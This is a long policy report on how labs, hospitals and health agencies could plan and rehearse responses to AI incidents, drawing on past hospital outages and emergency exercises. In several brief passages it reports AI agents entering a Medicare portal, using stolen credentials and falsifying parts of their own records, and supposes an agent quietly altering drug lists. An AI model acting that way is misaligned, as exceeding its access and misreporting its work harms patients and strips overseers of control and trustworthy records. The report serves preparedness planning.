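The 84 days in the Medicare case can't be divided as clearly. If OpenAI spent most of that time finding the breach in its records, it needs better ways to search them. If it spent weeks on legal review or on finding the right Australian official, a single joint drill could have shortened the delay considerably. OpenAI could show which it was by publishing the date its staff first saw the Medicare portal in an agent's logs.

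## What health agencies would face and what they have rehearsed

The agent that entered the Medicare portal reached an agency that pays for health care. Other AI incidents could affect the organisations that treat patients or control disease. A clinical AI tool could give wrong results at many hospitals at once, an attack or outage involving AI could take down hospital systems, or someone could use AI to help cause an outbreak. The table shows who would probably handle each, judging by who leads the response to similar emergencies now.

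| Incident | Who probably notices first | Who leads | What the lab may know | First-day decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical AI tool gives wrong results at many sites | A nurse, doctor or pharmacist who sees an odd result | The hospital and its supplier at first, then, if the tool counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US or the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK | Which model version changed, when, and which products use it | Whether to switch the tool off, which patients to recheck, whether to warn other hospitals |
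| An attack or outage takes down hospital systems | Hospital IT staff, or a ward whose screens have frozen | In the US, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for the health sector, with CISA and the FBI on the attack; in the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England, with the National Cyber Security Centre | Whether one of its agents is involved, which accounts the agent used, and whether it has stopped | Which systems to disconnect, whether to divert ambulances and postpone surgery |
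| AI helps someone cause an outbreak | A doctor or public health laboratory with an unusual case | In the US, state and local health departments with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the FBI if it looks deliberate; in the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care with the UK Health Security Agency, and the police | Whether a user asked about the pathogen, and what the model answered | Whom to test and isolate, what to tell the public, whether to ask labs to search their records |

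### When a clinical tool gives wrong results

Wrong results can go unnoticed for a long time because the hospital keeps running. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes the record systems of many American hospitals, had supplied the model to hundreds of them. At Michigan's hospital it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the analysis. The model hadn't broken down or been tampered with. Wong and colleagues found the problem by analysing more than 38,000 hospital stays, which nurses can't do while caring for patients.

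A sudden fault would be easier to see but could still look like a local mistake. Suppose a lab updates a model that supports prescribing tools at 40 hospitals, and the tools start to recommend too much of a drug for patients with weak kidneys. Each hospital might see two strange recommendations that week and suspect its own settings. Someone would have to collect reports from many of the hospitals to see the common cause. The lab could save them days by telling them when it changed the model.

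The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health organisations and companies that advises the government, gives hospitals a template for such cases in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The guide lists six kinds of AI incident: a model performing badly, an attacker manipulating a model, corrupted data, a leak of patients' information, an agent exceeding its authority, and a compromised component from a supplier. This list is wider than CISA's definition because it includes models that perform badly without any attack.

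In one of the guide's examples, a sepsis model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Out of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 60 instead of 85. Staff would have to catch the 25 it no longer flags, and they may be out of practice if they have relied on the model for years. The guide calls this "skill atrophy" and recommends that hospitals test at least once a year whether staff can do the work without the tool.

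On the first day, the hospital should work out which patients the faulty output may have affected, which decisions relied on it and over what period. The guide also calls for taking the tool out of use, saving the model and its logs before repairing anything, and notifying the supplier. If the model runs on a lab's computers, the hospital can't save it because it never had the weights, and the lab could replace the faulty version before anyone has saved a copy. A contract or joint plan should therefore require the lab to keep the faulty version.

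Switching off a faulty AI tool is not always the safest choice. A sepsis model that catches 60 cases in 100 may be worth keeping for a day while extra nurses check patients, but a tool that enters wrong doses should stop at once. An agent is harder to stop safely. If someone halts it while it is replacing one blood thinner with another, after it has cancelled the old drug but before it has ordered the new one, the patient gets neither. The guide calls for hospitals to have a way to interrupt an agent partway through a task and hold its pending actions for a person to review, which would protect this patient only if the person reviews them quickly.

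Many hospitals would first have to find out whether they use the faulty model. The council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often can't see all the AI components their suppliers use, which complicates the response when a model fails. A hospital should ask the suppliers of its riskiest tools for an "AI bill of materials", which names the underlying model and the companies that host it. In the governance guide's sample report to a hospital board, seven clinical systems all depend on one model provider. A hospital could rehearse the search cheaply by giving its purchasing office the name of a model and timing how long staff take to list every ward that uses it.

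### The missing playbooks

In November 2025 the council promised three AI playbooks, on recovering from incidents, threats to clinical work and running the security of AI systems. According to its *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), a task group of 115 health organisations would publish its guidance in stages through the first quarter of 2026. The list of publications in the council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026) includes a glossary, the supplier guide and the governance guide, but none of the three playbooks.

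The governance guide fills part of the gap with a four-part playbook template. The template's roles include an incident commander, a clinical safety lead and a vendor liaison, among others. It calls for a tabletop exercise at least once a year, with every kind of incident covered within two years. Required participants come from the hospital's clinical, security, privacy, legal and operational staff. The template doesn't require the AI supplier or the lab to attend, and the vendor liaison is a hospital employee.

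One of the guide's three leaders works at Google, which develops highly capable models. That makes the guide better, but hospitals still don't know whether a Google engineer would answer if they called. No lab could join a yearly tabletop exercise at each of the about 6,000 hospitals in the United States, but a lab could join one exercise for several hundred of them. The health sector has recently shown that it can organise an exercise of that size.

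### How regulators handle faulty medical devices

If an infusion pump in an American hospital delivers the wrong dose and a patient dies, the hospital has 10 working days to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them to the FDA, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The manufacturer usually starts any recall itself, but the FDA can order one if it refuses. The FDA grades recalls by the danger to patients, from class I for the most dangerous to class III for the least.

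The manufacturer then carries out "effectiveness checks", contacting some or all of its customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. Labs would benefit from doing the same, because these checks would reveal when a notice had gone unread. The October practices ask a lab to notify the people affected, but an email to a hospital's general inbox would count as notification even if nobody opened it over the weekend.

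The rest of the system applies less well to AI. A pump has a serial number and stays the same until somebody changes it, while a lab can change a hosted model overnight for every hospital that uses it. The lab can also fix the model faster, by restoring the previous version without sending anyone to a ward. But the model's wrong results remain in patients' records, where other doctors may rely on them, so a recall has to cover the tool's past output as well as the tool itself.

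Many AI tools also fall outside the device rules. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative work, as well as some software that supports clinical decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. A general chatbot that a doctor consults is not usually a medical device. A fault in one lab's model could therefore require the maker of an X-ray tool to report to the FDA, but not a company that uses the model to write up consultations. The lab would often have no duty to report because it didn't make either product, even though it could be the first to know that both have the same fault.

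### Rehearsing the loss of hospital systems

Hospitals call the time they spend working without computers "downtime". Staff write on paper charts, carry test results by hand and look up drug doses in books. In the United States, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), a part of HHS, leads on health-sector cyberattacks. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) points hospitals to the council's AI guides, to guidance on keeping downtime procedures current and to basic defences such as prompt software updates. ASPR also discusses AI security with other federal agencies so that national policy reflects the particular risks to health care.

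Hospitals can choose from several planning templates. The council's *Coordinated Healthcare Incident Response Plan (CHIRP)* (2023) has a section on synchronising command centres. Without this, a security team might disconnect the blood-testing system to stop an intruder while clinicians in another room are relying on it for a patient in surgery. The council also has a checklist for running a hospital through an extended outage, which each organisation can adapt to its size, 24x7 reported. The Greater New York Hospital Association's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024) covers departments such as finance and building security as well as clinical teams. All three are written for a cyberattack or technical disruption, but most of the tasks would be the same if an AI agent had caused it.

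On 21 and 22 July 2026, the Health Sector Coordinating Council and Health-ISAC, the body through which health organisations share security information, held Operation Vital Signs. The council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) calls it the first national tabletop exercise designed specifically for the health sector. On average, more than 500 people took part online each day, from organisations with fewer than 100 employees to some with more than 10,000. In the scenario, their organisations lost outside services and the identity systems that check who may log in. Participants had eight hours to work out how to keep operating, whom to ask for help and how to recover.

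According to the recap, the clearest early benefit was that participants exchanged contacts, reporting routes and practical resources. They also connected the scenario to patient care, supplies and legal decisions, which a security team working alone might have missed. These findings come from initial feedback, most of it very positive, but enjoying an exercise is not strong evidence of being prepared by it. The organisers planned to review a full public report in November 2026. The recap doesn't name the participants, so it is unclear whether an AI lab took part.

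By coincidence, the exercise began on the day OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The next exercise could build on that news by telling participants that an AI lab's agent had used stolen credentials at several health suppliers. They would have to decide whom to call at the lab and what to ask.

Health-ISAC had already held smaller exercises with the government. Its *Hobby Exercise 2024 After Action Report* describes the fifth in the series, an all-day workshop and tabletop exercise for members and federal agencies in Washington in June 2024. The report examines the health sector's dependence on a few suppliers and incidents in which data become unreliable. Both problems would be central to many AI incidents. Health-ISAC has separately reported gaps in coordination between cyber and physical security teams, which could matter if, for example, an outage also disabled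 a hospital's door locks.

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in nearby Reston the same month, and Fox's *CISA leads tabletop exercise focusing on hacked AI* lists no health agency among the participants. The labs rehearsed an AI incident within a few weeks of hospitals rehearsing a cyberattack, apparently without the two groups meeting.

The newest effort is also separate from the labs. In August, the Coalition for Health AI (2026), a non-profit founded by clinicians, announced a group of nearly 100 members to write playbooks on the cyber risks of the most capable models, due at the end of 2026. It acted after Anthropic released its Mythos-class models, which the coalition expects to speed up attacks on hospitals but also to help defenders. The 14-member leadership council comes mainly from hospitals, insurers and health technology companies, and includes nobody from a lab that develops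 such models. One member, Ed Gaudet of the company Censinet, also helped lead the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which may keep the two sets of advice from contradicting each other. The announcement focuses on attackers who use a model, so hospitals would still need a plan for a model that goes wrong by itself.

### What three large failures did to patients

Three failures in 2024 are better evidence than any tabletop exercise of what happens when hospitals lose a shared supplier. On 21 February, criminals disabled Change Healthcare with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company handled about 15 billion transactions a year, carrying insurance claims, payments and prescriptions for much of the American health system. The hospitals' own computers still worked, so downtime procedures for their wards were little help. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance,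 and hospitals couldn't bill.

In March 2024, the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals about the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a billing company. 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting an insurer to authorise treatment, and 94% reported a financial effect. The association was asking the government for financial help at the time, and the hospitals assessed the effects themselves, so the survey is better evidence of how widely the disruption spread than of how much it harmed patients. Few hospitals would have listed a billing company among the services patients depend on, and they could just as easily overlook an AI model that drafts requests to insurers.

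On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. In June 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

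The manual fallback also caused a shortage of type O blood. Without the usual systems, hospitals couldn't match patients' blood as fast as normal, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people. NHS Blood and Transplant appealed for donors in June. In July, with too few donors booked and demand still high, it asked hospitals across England to restrict their use of type O. A hospital drill would probably not have revealed this problem, because each hospital's plan to use type O was reasonable on its own. Staff in an operations centre that included the blood service could have asked on the first day how long the stock would last.

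CrowdStrike's failure involved no attacker. On 19 July the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But crashed computers often couldn't download the fix, so staff had to repair many by hand. In England, family doctors lost access to a widely used system for appointments and records.

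In a 2025 study, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego used internet scans to estimate how the CrowdStrike outage affected American hospitals. They found disruptions on the day of the outage at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could measure, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went offline, 239 directly supported patient care. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the affected networks ran its software, and some of the disruptions may well have had other causes. The scans also couldn't show whether any patients were harmed. The study is still a rare independent measurement, since hospitals have little reason to publish their own failures.

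The difference between 78 minutes and the much longer repair matters for a joint plan. A lab that promises to stop a faulty agent within an hour promises only to stop new damage. Hospitals should base their staffing on a separate estimate of when their systems will work again.

None of the three cases involved an AI system acting on its own. The Synnovis attackers wanted money, and the CrowdStrike file did the same thing to every computer it crashed. An agent might try another route after staff block the first, or move on to a neighbouring hospital that has just agreed to take diverted patients. It might also change data without taking anything offline. When systems go down, staff usually switch to paper and copy the last known drug list from a backup, but the backup would also be wrong if an agent had been altering drug lists for a week. This is plausible, because the agents in the Hugging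 Face case falsified parts of some of their own records. A downtime drill could test for it by giving staff a printed drug list with a few dangerous errors and seeing who catches them.

In the two ransomware attacks, the companies that hospitals relied on could not stop the attackers, though Synnovis could tell hospitals which tests had stopped. An AI lab would be in a position closer to that of CrowdStrike, which could withdraw its own faulty update. The lab might be able to stop its agent and say what the agent had changed, which would make recovery much faster than in London. Hospitals can plan for that help, but they should also plan for the week in which nobody yet knows whose agent it is.

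### When AI helps to cause an outbreak

Lab leaders regularly name a pathogen engineered with AI as the risk that worries them most, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The article calls this scenario plausible rather than likely. It cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The figure reflects opinions about something that has never happened. It is also not an estimate for an engineered outbreak, because the dangerous capabilities it covers include much more than help with chemical or biological weapons.

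The first doctor to see a patient would notice an unusual illness but probably not suspect AI. The public health laboratory would test for familiar causes. The first decisions would be the same as in a natural outbreak: isolate patients, protect staff, trace contacts and tell the public what to do. AI would become relevant when investigators asked whether someone had made the pathogen and whether it would resist standard drugs.

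An AI lab might be able to help with both questions. If a user had asked its model how to make a known virus resistant to a particular drug, doctors would want to know before giving that drug to hundreds of people. The health agency would need to describe the pathogen to several labs, and each lab would need to search its records without exposing those of thousands of innocent biologists. Lawyers should agree beforehand on who may request such a search and what the lab may hand over. The search may also find nothing, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case no lab has a record of the conversation.

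RAND's games about an AI-generated virus come closest to rehearsing this scenario. Health agencies' larger exercises have used ordinary fictional outbreaks.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has held two exercises under the name Polaris. *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025) describes the first, a two-day simulation in April 2025 with more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies, emergency networks and other partners. Participants responded to a fictional virus spreading around the world and tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for coordinating emergency staff and sending experts between countries. Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026, involved 26 countries and areas, 25 partner agencies and more than 600 experts, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). The Pan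 American Health Organization's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname among the participating countries.

WHO's release on Polaris II, which Fiocruz republished, says participants tried AI tools for organising and planning their workforce. AI was therefore included as a tool for responders, and there is no sign that an AI lab took part in either exercise. The corps could still be valuable in an AI-assisted outbreak because it gives health officials known counterparts abroad. If a health ministry learned something from an AI lab in another country, it could tell those counterparts.

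The UK's Exercise Pegasus was much larger. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement, calls it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. It involved every government department, the devolved governments and the local resilience forums in which emergency services and councils plan together. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Participants responded to the virus's emergence on 18 September 2025, tried to contain it on 9 October and tried to limit its damage on 30 October. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

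A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, according to the record on Westminster Brief. The organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four population surveys, involving 2,000 members of the public. Businesses and academics contributed, but no one mentioned an AI lab in the statement or the debate.

A member of the Lords objected that a real pandemic is relentless, while Pegasus took place on separate days with weeks of rest in between. The minister replied that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to add realism, and that the exercise aimed to ensure people knew each other and the processes worked. Focus groups can't reproduce exhaustion, so the objection stands. It also applies to long hospital outages, because Operation Vital Signs lasted only eight hours while the disruption from the Synnovis attack lasted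 months.

The early findings concern decision-making more than medicine. The UK government (2026) reported that Pegasus had shown a need for clearer decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance, particularly for local systems. In the Lords debate, another member relayed feedback from local forums that they now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The two accounts could both be true, since an exercise can help people understand arrangements that are still vague. The government has promised a full report by winter 2026.

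Guernsey also took part and did well in governance and in joint work between agencies. Its director of public health, Nicola Brink, told Guernsey Press that one lesson was the importance of communication and community involvement.

An AI lab could join an exercise like Pegasus without a new scenario. On the second day, controllers could tell the health agency that sequencing suggests an engineered virus, and at the same time tell the lab's duty officer that a user had asked suspicious questions about enteroviruses in the spring. Neither would know what the other had heard. Evaluators could then time how long the information took to reach the doctors choosing a treatment, and note each time someone stopped to ask a lawyer.

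## Studies of whether exercises improve real responses

Labs and agencies have held too few joint AI exercises for anyone to measure whether they help. Hospitals and emergency services have rehearsed bombings, outbreaks and chemical spills for decades, so research on those exercises is the best guide available. It fairly consistently shows that participants learn something. The evidence that they then handle real emergencies better is much weaker, partly because researchers can't control when emergencies happen.

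### What the reviews counted

In a 2017 review of 86 studies of exercises for health staff, Skryabina and colleagues found that participants usually gained confidence and knowledge of plans and procedures. Organisations often found gaps in their plans. But only a few studies followed the effects on daily work or on a real response, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the benefits lasted.

Researchers often sort these outcomes with the Kirkpatrick model, a scale for evaluating training. Level 1 is reaction (whether participants liked it), level 2 is learning, level 3 is behaviour at work, and level 4 is results, such as fewer deaths. An exercise can do well on the first two levels without helping patients.

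Newer reviews have the same gap. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of tabletop exercises about treating casualties before they reach hospital. Ten measured reaction and ten measured learning, but only two measured behaviour and three measured results. Five asked participants how confident they felt. Eight scored performance during the exercise, for example how accurately players sorted casualties by urgency. That is better evidence than confidence, but sorting casualties is much easier in a meeting room than at the scene of a real incident.

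One of the two behaviour studies followed a Swedish course whose participants later took on roles such as preparedness coordinator for their departments. This is evidence about their careers more than about how they would manage an emergency. The other followed hospital staff who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Most of the surveyed staff who had taken part in an exercise had attended an operational one, so the study is weak evidence for tabletop exercises.

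Full-scale exercises cost far more, but the research on them is no stronger. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies, all observational. Only one followed responders into a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise, where researchers timed the responders' tasks and recorded deaths. Eleven studies didn't mention a debrief. Some of those exercises may have included one that went unreported, though that would be a surprising omission.

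The studies also tend to be poorly reported. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found that only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Many of the lessons came from the people who had designed the exercises, who had reason to judge them favorably.

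Participants' favorable ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an exercise improves responses. According to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in a pandemic tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed afterward that they were better prepared. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps, supposedly one of their main purposes.

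### Trials and before-and-after studies

Only one of the 13 tabletop studies was a randomised trial. The researchers gave 83 Thai paramedic students a 40-minute session with ten simulated victims, scored their sorting of the casualties, and tested their knowledge again a week later. Randomisation reduces the bias that arises because keen, capable staff are more likely to volunteer for exercises, but the trial didn't measure how the students would perform in a real emergency years later.

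The four before-and-after studies in the same review had only 12, 18, 40 and 52 participants. Another before-and-after study, *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, found that nurses' average knowledge score rose significantly after a tabletop programme. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking a similar test twice. The nurses probably learned something, but a written test can't show whether they would isolate the right patient on a busy night.

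Researchers have rarely compared tabletop and operational exercises directly. The most useful indirect evidence comes from the Emergo Train System, in which staff work in real time to treat and move patients represented by magnetic figures on whiteboards. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* that such simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. This is encouraging for AI incidents, where realistic time pressure and telephone calls probably matter more than physical equipment such as ambulances. But the time pressure may be essential, since operational exercises have revealed errors that earlier discussions missed.

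### Hospital staff after the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. By chance, the region's health services had held two exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 simulated casualties. A week later, Exercise Socrates used the Emergo Train System to rehearse a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport, with 187 simulated casualties. Both used a draft plan that assigned each hospital a set number of patients in advance, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone hospitals to find beds.

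*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health staff who had responded to the 2017 attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had attended a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had attended gave their own training a higher average rating, 3.61 against 3.06. This was the only statistically significant difference among 18 comparisons of training, roles, performance and resources, and it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups rated their own performance on the night almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94.

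Skryabina and colleagues surveyed volunteers who rated themselves, so they overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Three of the researchers also worked for the department that delivered the exercises, although they weren't on the delivery teams.

The similar performance ratings don't show that the exercises failed, either. The sample was small, and nearly half of the comparison group had practised their major incident plan within the past three years. Staff who had been at Socrates also guided colleagues who hadn't, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

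Interviews with 21 of the staff are more convincing because they describe specific changes. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries after learning to do so in the exercise. A hospital moved patients in one direction through the building. Before the attack, a blood service fixed small faults that would have slowed its response that night. Managers were willing to use the unfinished distribution plan because the Socrates exercise had shown that hospitals could take the planned numbers. A future study could usefully check claims like these against theatre and transfusion records.

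The survey also allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Of the 20 people who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only Elsa. These groups are tiny, and the exercises differed in more than format. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had hands-on roles, and the Socrates scenario happened to resemble the real attack.

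Nobody knows how long the benefit would have lasted. One respondent panicked for a couple of minutes, found her action card and then "worked like clockwork". She wasn't sure she would have done the same six months after the exercise.

### The warnings from Winchester Accord

Police, fire and ambulance services rehearsed for a terrorist attack a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, but their joint response to the bombing went badly. The rehearsal, Exercise Winchester Accord, was a staged attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at Manchester's Trafford Centre in May 2016. Firefighters arrived at the exercise 90 minutes late. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reported that they reached the real bombing about two hours late.

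The exercise had also overwhelmed the force duty officer, the police officer who directs the first stage of a major response. *A Litany of Failure* describes how the police explained this finding away. In July 2016 another exercise, Sherman, simulated an attack in the foyer where the bomber later struck. According to The Independent, counsel to the public inquiry said all the problems seen in the exercises recurred in some form on the night of the bombing. Greater Manchester Police had a contingency plan for the arena, but the British Transport Police didn't know about it.

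According to ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry*, the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, found that many of the failures had already appeared in exercises or real emergencies. JESIP, the national programme for joint working, almost completely failed. Commanders from the three services didn't gather in one place and had no effective way to talk to each other, IFSEC Global noted. Only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*.

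Researchers had anticipated part of this before the attack. They gave 13 teams of commanders from different services a simulated terrorist incident and asked whether they would send non-specialist responders into the danger zone to treat casualties. Only four teams chose to, one of the researchers wrote in Medical Xpress (2022), and many spent a long time deliberating. The commanders all wanted "to save lives", but disagreed about what that required. A lab and a hospital could disagree in the same way. Both might want to protect patients, but the lab might think this means stopping its AI agent at once, while the hospital needs the agent to finish a drug order it has half changed.

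The hospital study and the inquiry can both be right. The hospitals practised a particular plan, fixed some of the faults within weeks and used the plan soon afterwards with many of the same staff. The emergency services found faults and still had them a year later. The evidence also differs in quality. The inquiry could compare witnesses' accounts with records, while the hospital study relied on what staff said about themselves. Even so, the contrast suggests that the benefit of an exercise depends heavily on what people do in the weeks after it.

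### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic. The report on the exercise found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters reported in *Lloyd*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ, that ministers' officials had withheld the lessons from councils, which would have had to act on many of them.

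The follow-up was slow. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the board overseeing pandemic flu work recognised in February 2018 that somebody should define "vulnerable individuals", but officials didn't do enough about it. By 2019 the improvement programme was two years behind schedule, and planning for a no-deal Brexit then delayed it further, The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reported. The inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020.

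It is hard to know how much the other 14 would have helped. Cygnus began with flu already widespread, so it tested how Britain would cope with a pandemic more than how it might contain one. Better plans for care homes would have been useful in 2020, but Britain would still have lacked mass testing even if it had fixed every problem Cygnus identified.

The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, resembled the COVID-19 pandemic even more closely. The Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise between January and August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The department's draft report, from October 2019, described confusion about which federal agency was in charge and a shortage of domestic capacity to make protective equipment. The New York Times published the draft in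 March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of masks.

The department had only a few months to act on the report, which was too little time to build a mask industry, but it could have settled who was in charge. A joint after-action report on an AI exercise should separate corrections that need only a decision, such as who makes a telephone call, from those that need something built, such as an expensive new monitoring system, so that the first kind doesn't have to wait for the second.

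### Exercises that mainly reassure

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion did reveal problems, but critics worry more about exercises that can't. Organisers often build the scenario from the same assumptions as the plan, so the plan will probably work in the exercise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on single worst-case scenarios, and called risk assessment that ignores practical capacity "an academic exercise". An AI tabletop exercise would have the same flaw if its organisers assumed that the lab would always answer the telephone.

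Organizations may also measure attendance instead of readiness because attendance is much easier to count. The NHS standards in force at the time of the Manchester study required a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years. A hospital could meet all of these requirements and still find the same fault in each exercise.

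The sociologist Lee Clarke made the most radical criticism in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for huge oil spills, a nuclear power station accident and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". The organisations had almost no experience of these events, so they made their plans plausible by comparing the events to familiar ones. For example, they likened evacuating cities before a nuclear war to evacuating them before a hurricane. The plans did little to prepare anyone, but they helped persuade the public and regulators that the danger was under control. In 2009 the political scientist Thomas Birkland extended the idea to "lessons learned" reports, which officials can publish to show they have acted before anyone has learned from the event.

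Clarke's criticism applies well to AI, because labs and agencies have little experience of severe incidents and are borrowing their methods from chemical spills and cyberattacks. An exercise could make matters worse by making a fantasy plan look proven. It could also reveal the plan's flaws, if the organisers allow the plan to fail and publish the result. Cygnus did expose the weakness of Britain's plans, and Clarke's argument fits the secrecy that followed better than it fits the exercise itself.

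### Corrections, outsiders and retests

Supporters of exercises have practical answers to these objections. Measurable objectives, such as FEMA's 15-minute alert, make it possible to fail an exercise, and outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes an October 2023 mass casualty exercise at Yoseftal Hospital in Israel, where evaluators affiliated with the health department assessed the response and trainers used their findings to design a programme for the hospital. Evaluators also need training. Chambers and colleagues stress having enough trained staff to find the root causes of failures, yet only five of the 20 full-scale exercise studies that Pek and colleagues reviewed reported training their evaluators.

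Publishing an exercise's findings makes them harder to bury. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, followed by an action plan that names who will do what, with exceptions for national security. Exercise Pegasus seems likely to miss that deadline unless the three months are counted from its planned fourth phase.

Corrections also need retesting, as FEMA advises. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu argues the same for joint cyber exercises. Hsu works for AttackIQ, which sells security testing, so she has an interest in more of it, but she is right. Winchester Accord is a good example. If the services had repeated the exercise that autumn, including the test of the fire service's arrival, they would have known before the bombing whether they had fixed the delay.

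No trial has compared exercises that have these features with exercises that lack them. The case for the features rests mostly on common sense and on failures like Manchester's. But they add little to the cost of an exercise, and people would probably learn little without them.

### Measures for an AI exercise

A joint AI exercise should produce numerical results that could reflect badly on its funders. The measures proposed below are based on the failures described above.

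| Measure | How to collect it | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person with authority | Start timing when the hospital calls the lab, and stop when someone who can halt the agent answers | A receptionist, or an analyst who promises to pass it on |
| Time to a usable warning | Ask the hospital's duty manager what she will do first, after the warning arrives | An email that nobody has opened |
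| Time to confirmed containment | Have the hospital check that the simulated agent has lost access to its systems | The lab's own announcement that it has stopped the agent |
| Agreement between teams | Give several teams the same decision and compare their answers and times | One team's consensus after a long discussion |
| Repeated failures | Compare the findings with the previous after-action report | A new name for an old problem |
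| Share of corrections closed, and share that pass a retest | Fix the list on the day the parties agree the report | Corrections that somebody has quietly dropped from the list |

The first measure needs repetition because one successful call is weak evidence. Suppose a hospital calls a lab without warning at 12 random times in a year and reaches the right person within 15 minutes every time. The lab's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, since at that rate 12 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). After 60 successes in a row, the same calculation gives a rate of about 5%. A lab could reach 60 calls quickly if a dozen hospitals each placed five, and each call would take only a few minutes.

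Reports should give the share of corrections that passed a retest alongside the share that were closed. If an exercise leads to ten corrections and the parties close eight, they can report 80% closed. But if they have retested only five of those eight, and three passed, they have evidence that three of the ten problems, or 30%, are fixed. The report should also name the people responsible for the other seven.

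## How mass events are planned, with the 2026 World Cup as the case

The opening day of a mass event sets a deadline for fixing the faults that exercises reveal, which exercises alone lack. Nothing forced Manchester's emergency services to fix the faults seen in Winchester Accord by a particular date. World Cup hosts know years ahead when and where the crowds will arrive, so they can plan backwards from the opening match.

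The 2026 tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July and was the largest yet, with 48 teams and 104 matches in 16 cities across the United States, Canada and Mexico. FIFA, which runs the World Cup, counted 645 official sites, including hotels and training grounds, and stadium attendance of more than 6.8 million, according to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026).

### Working backwards from the opening match

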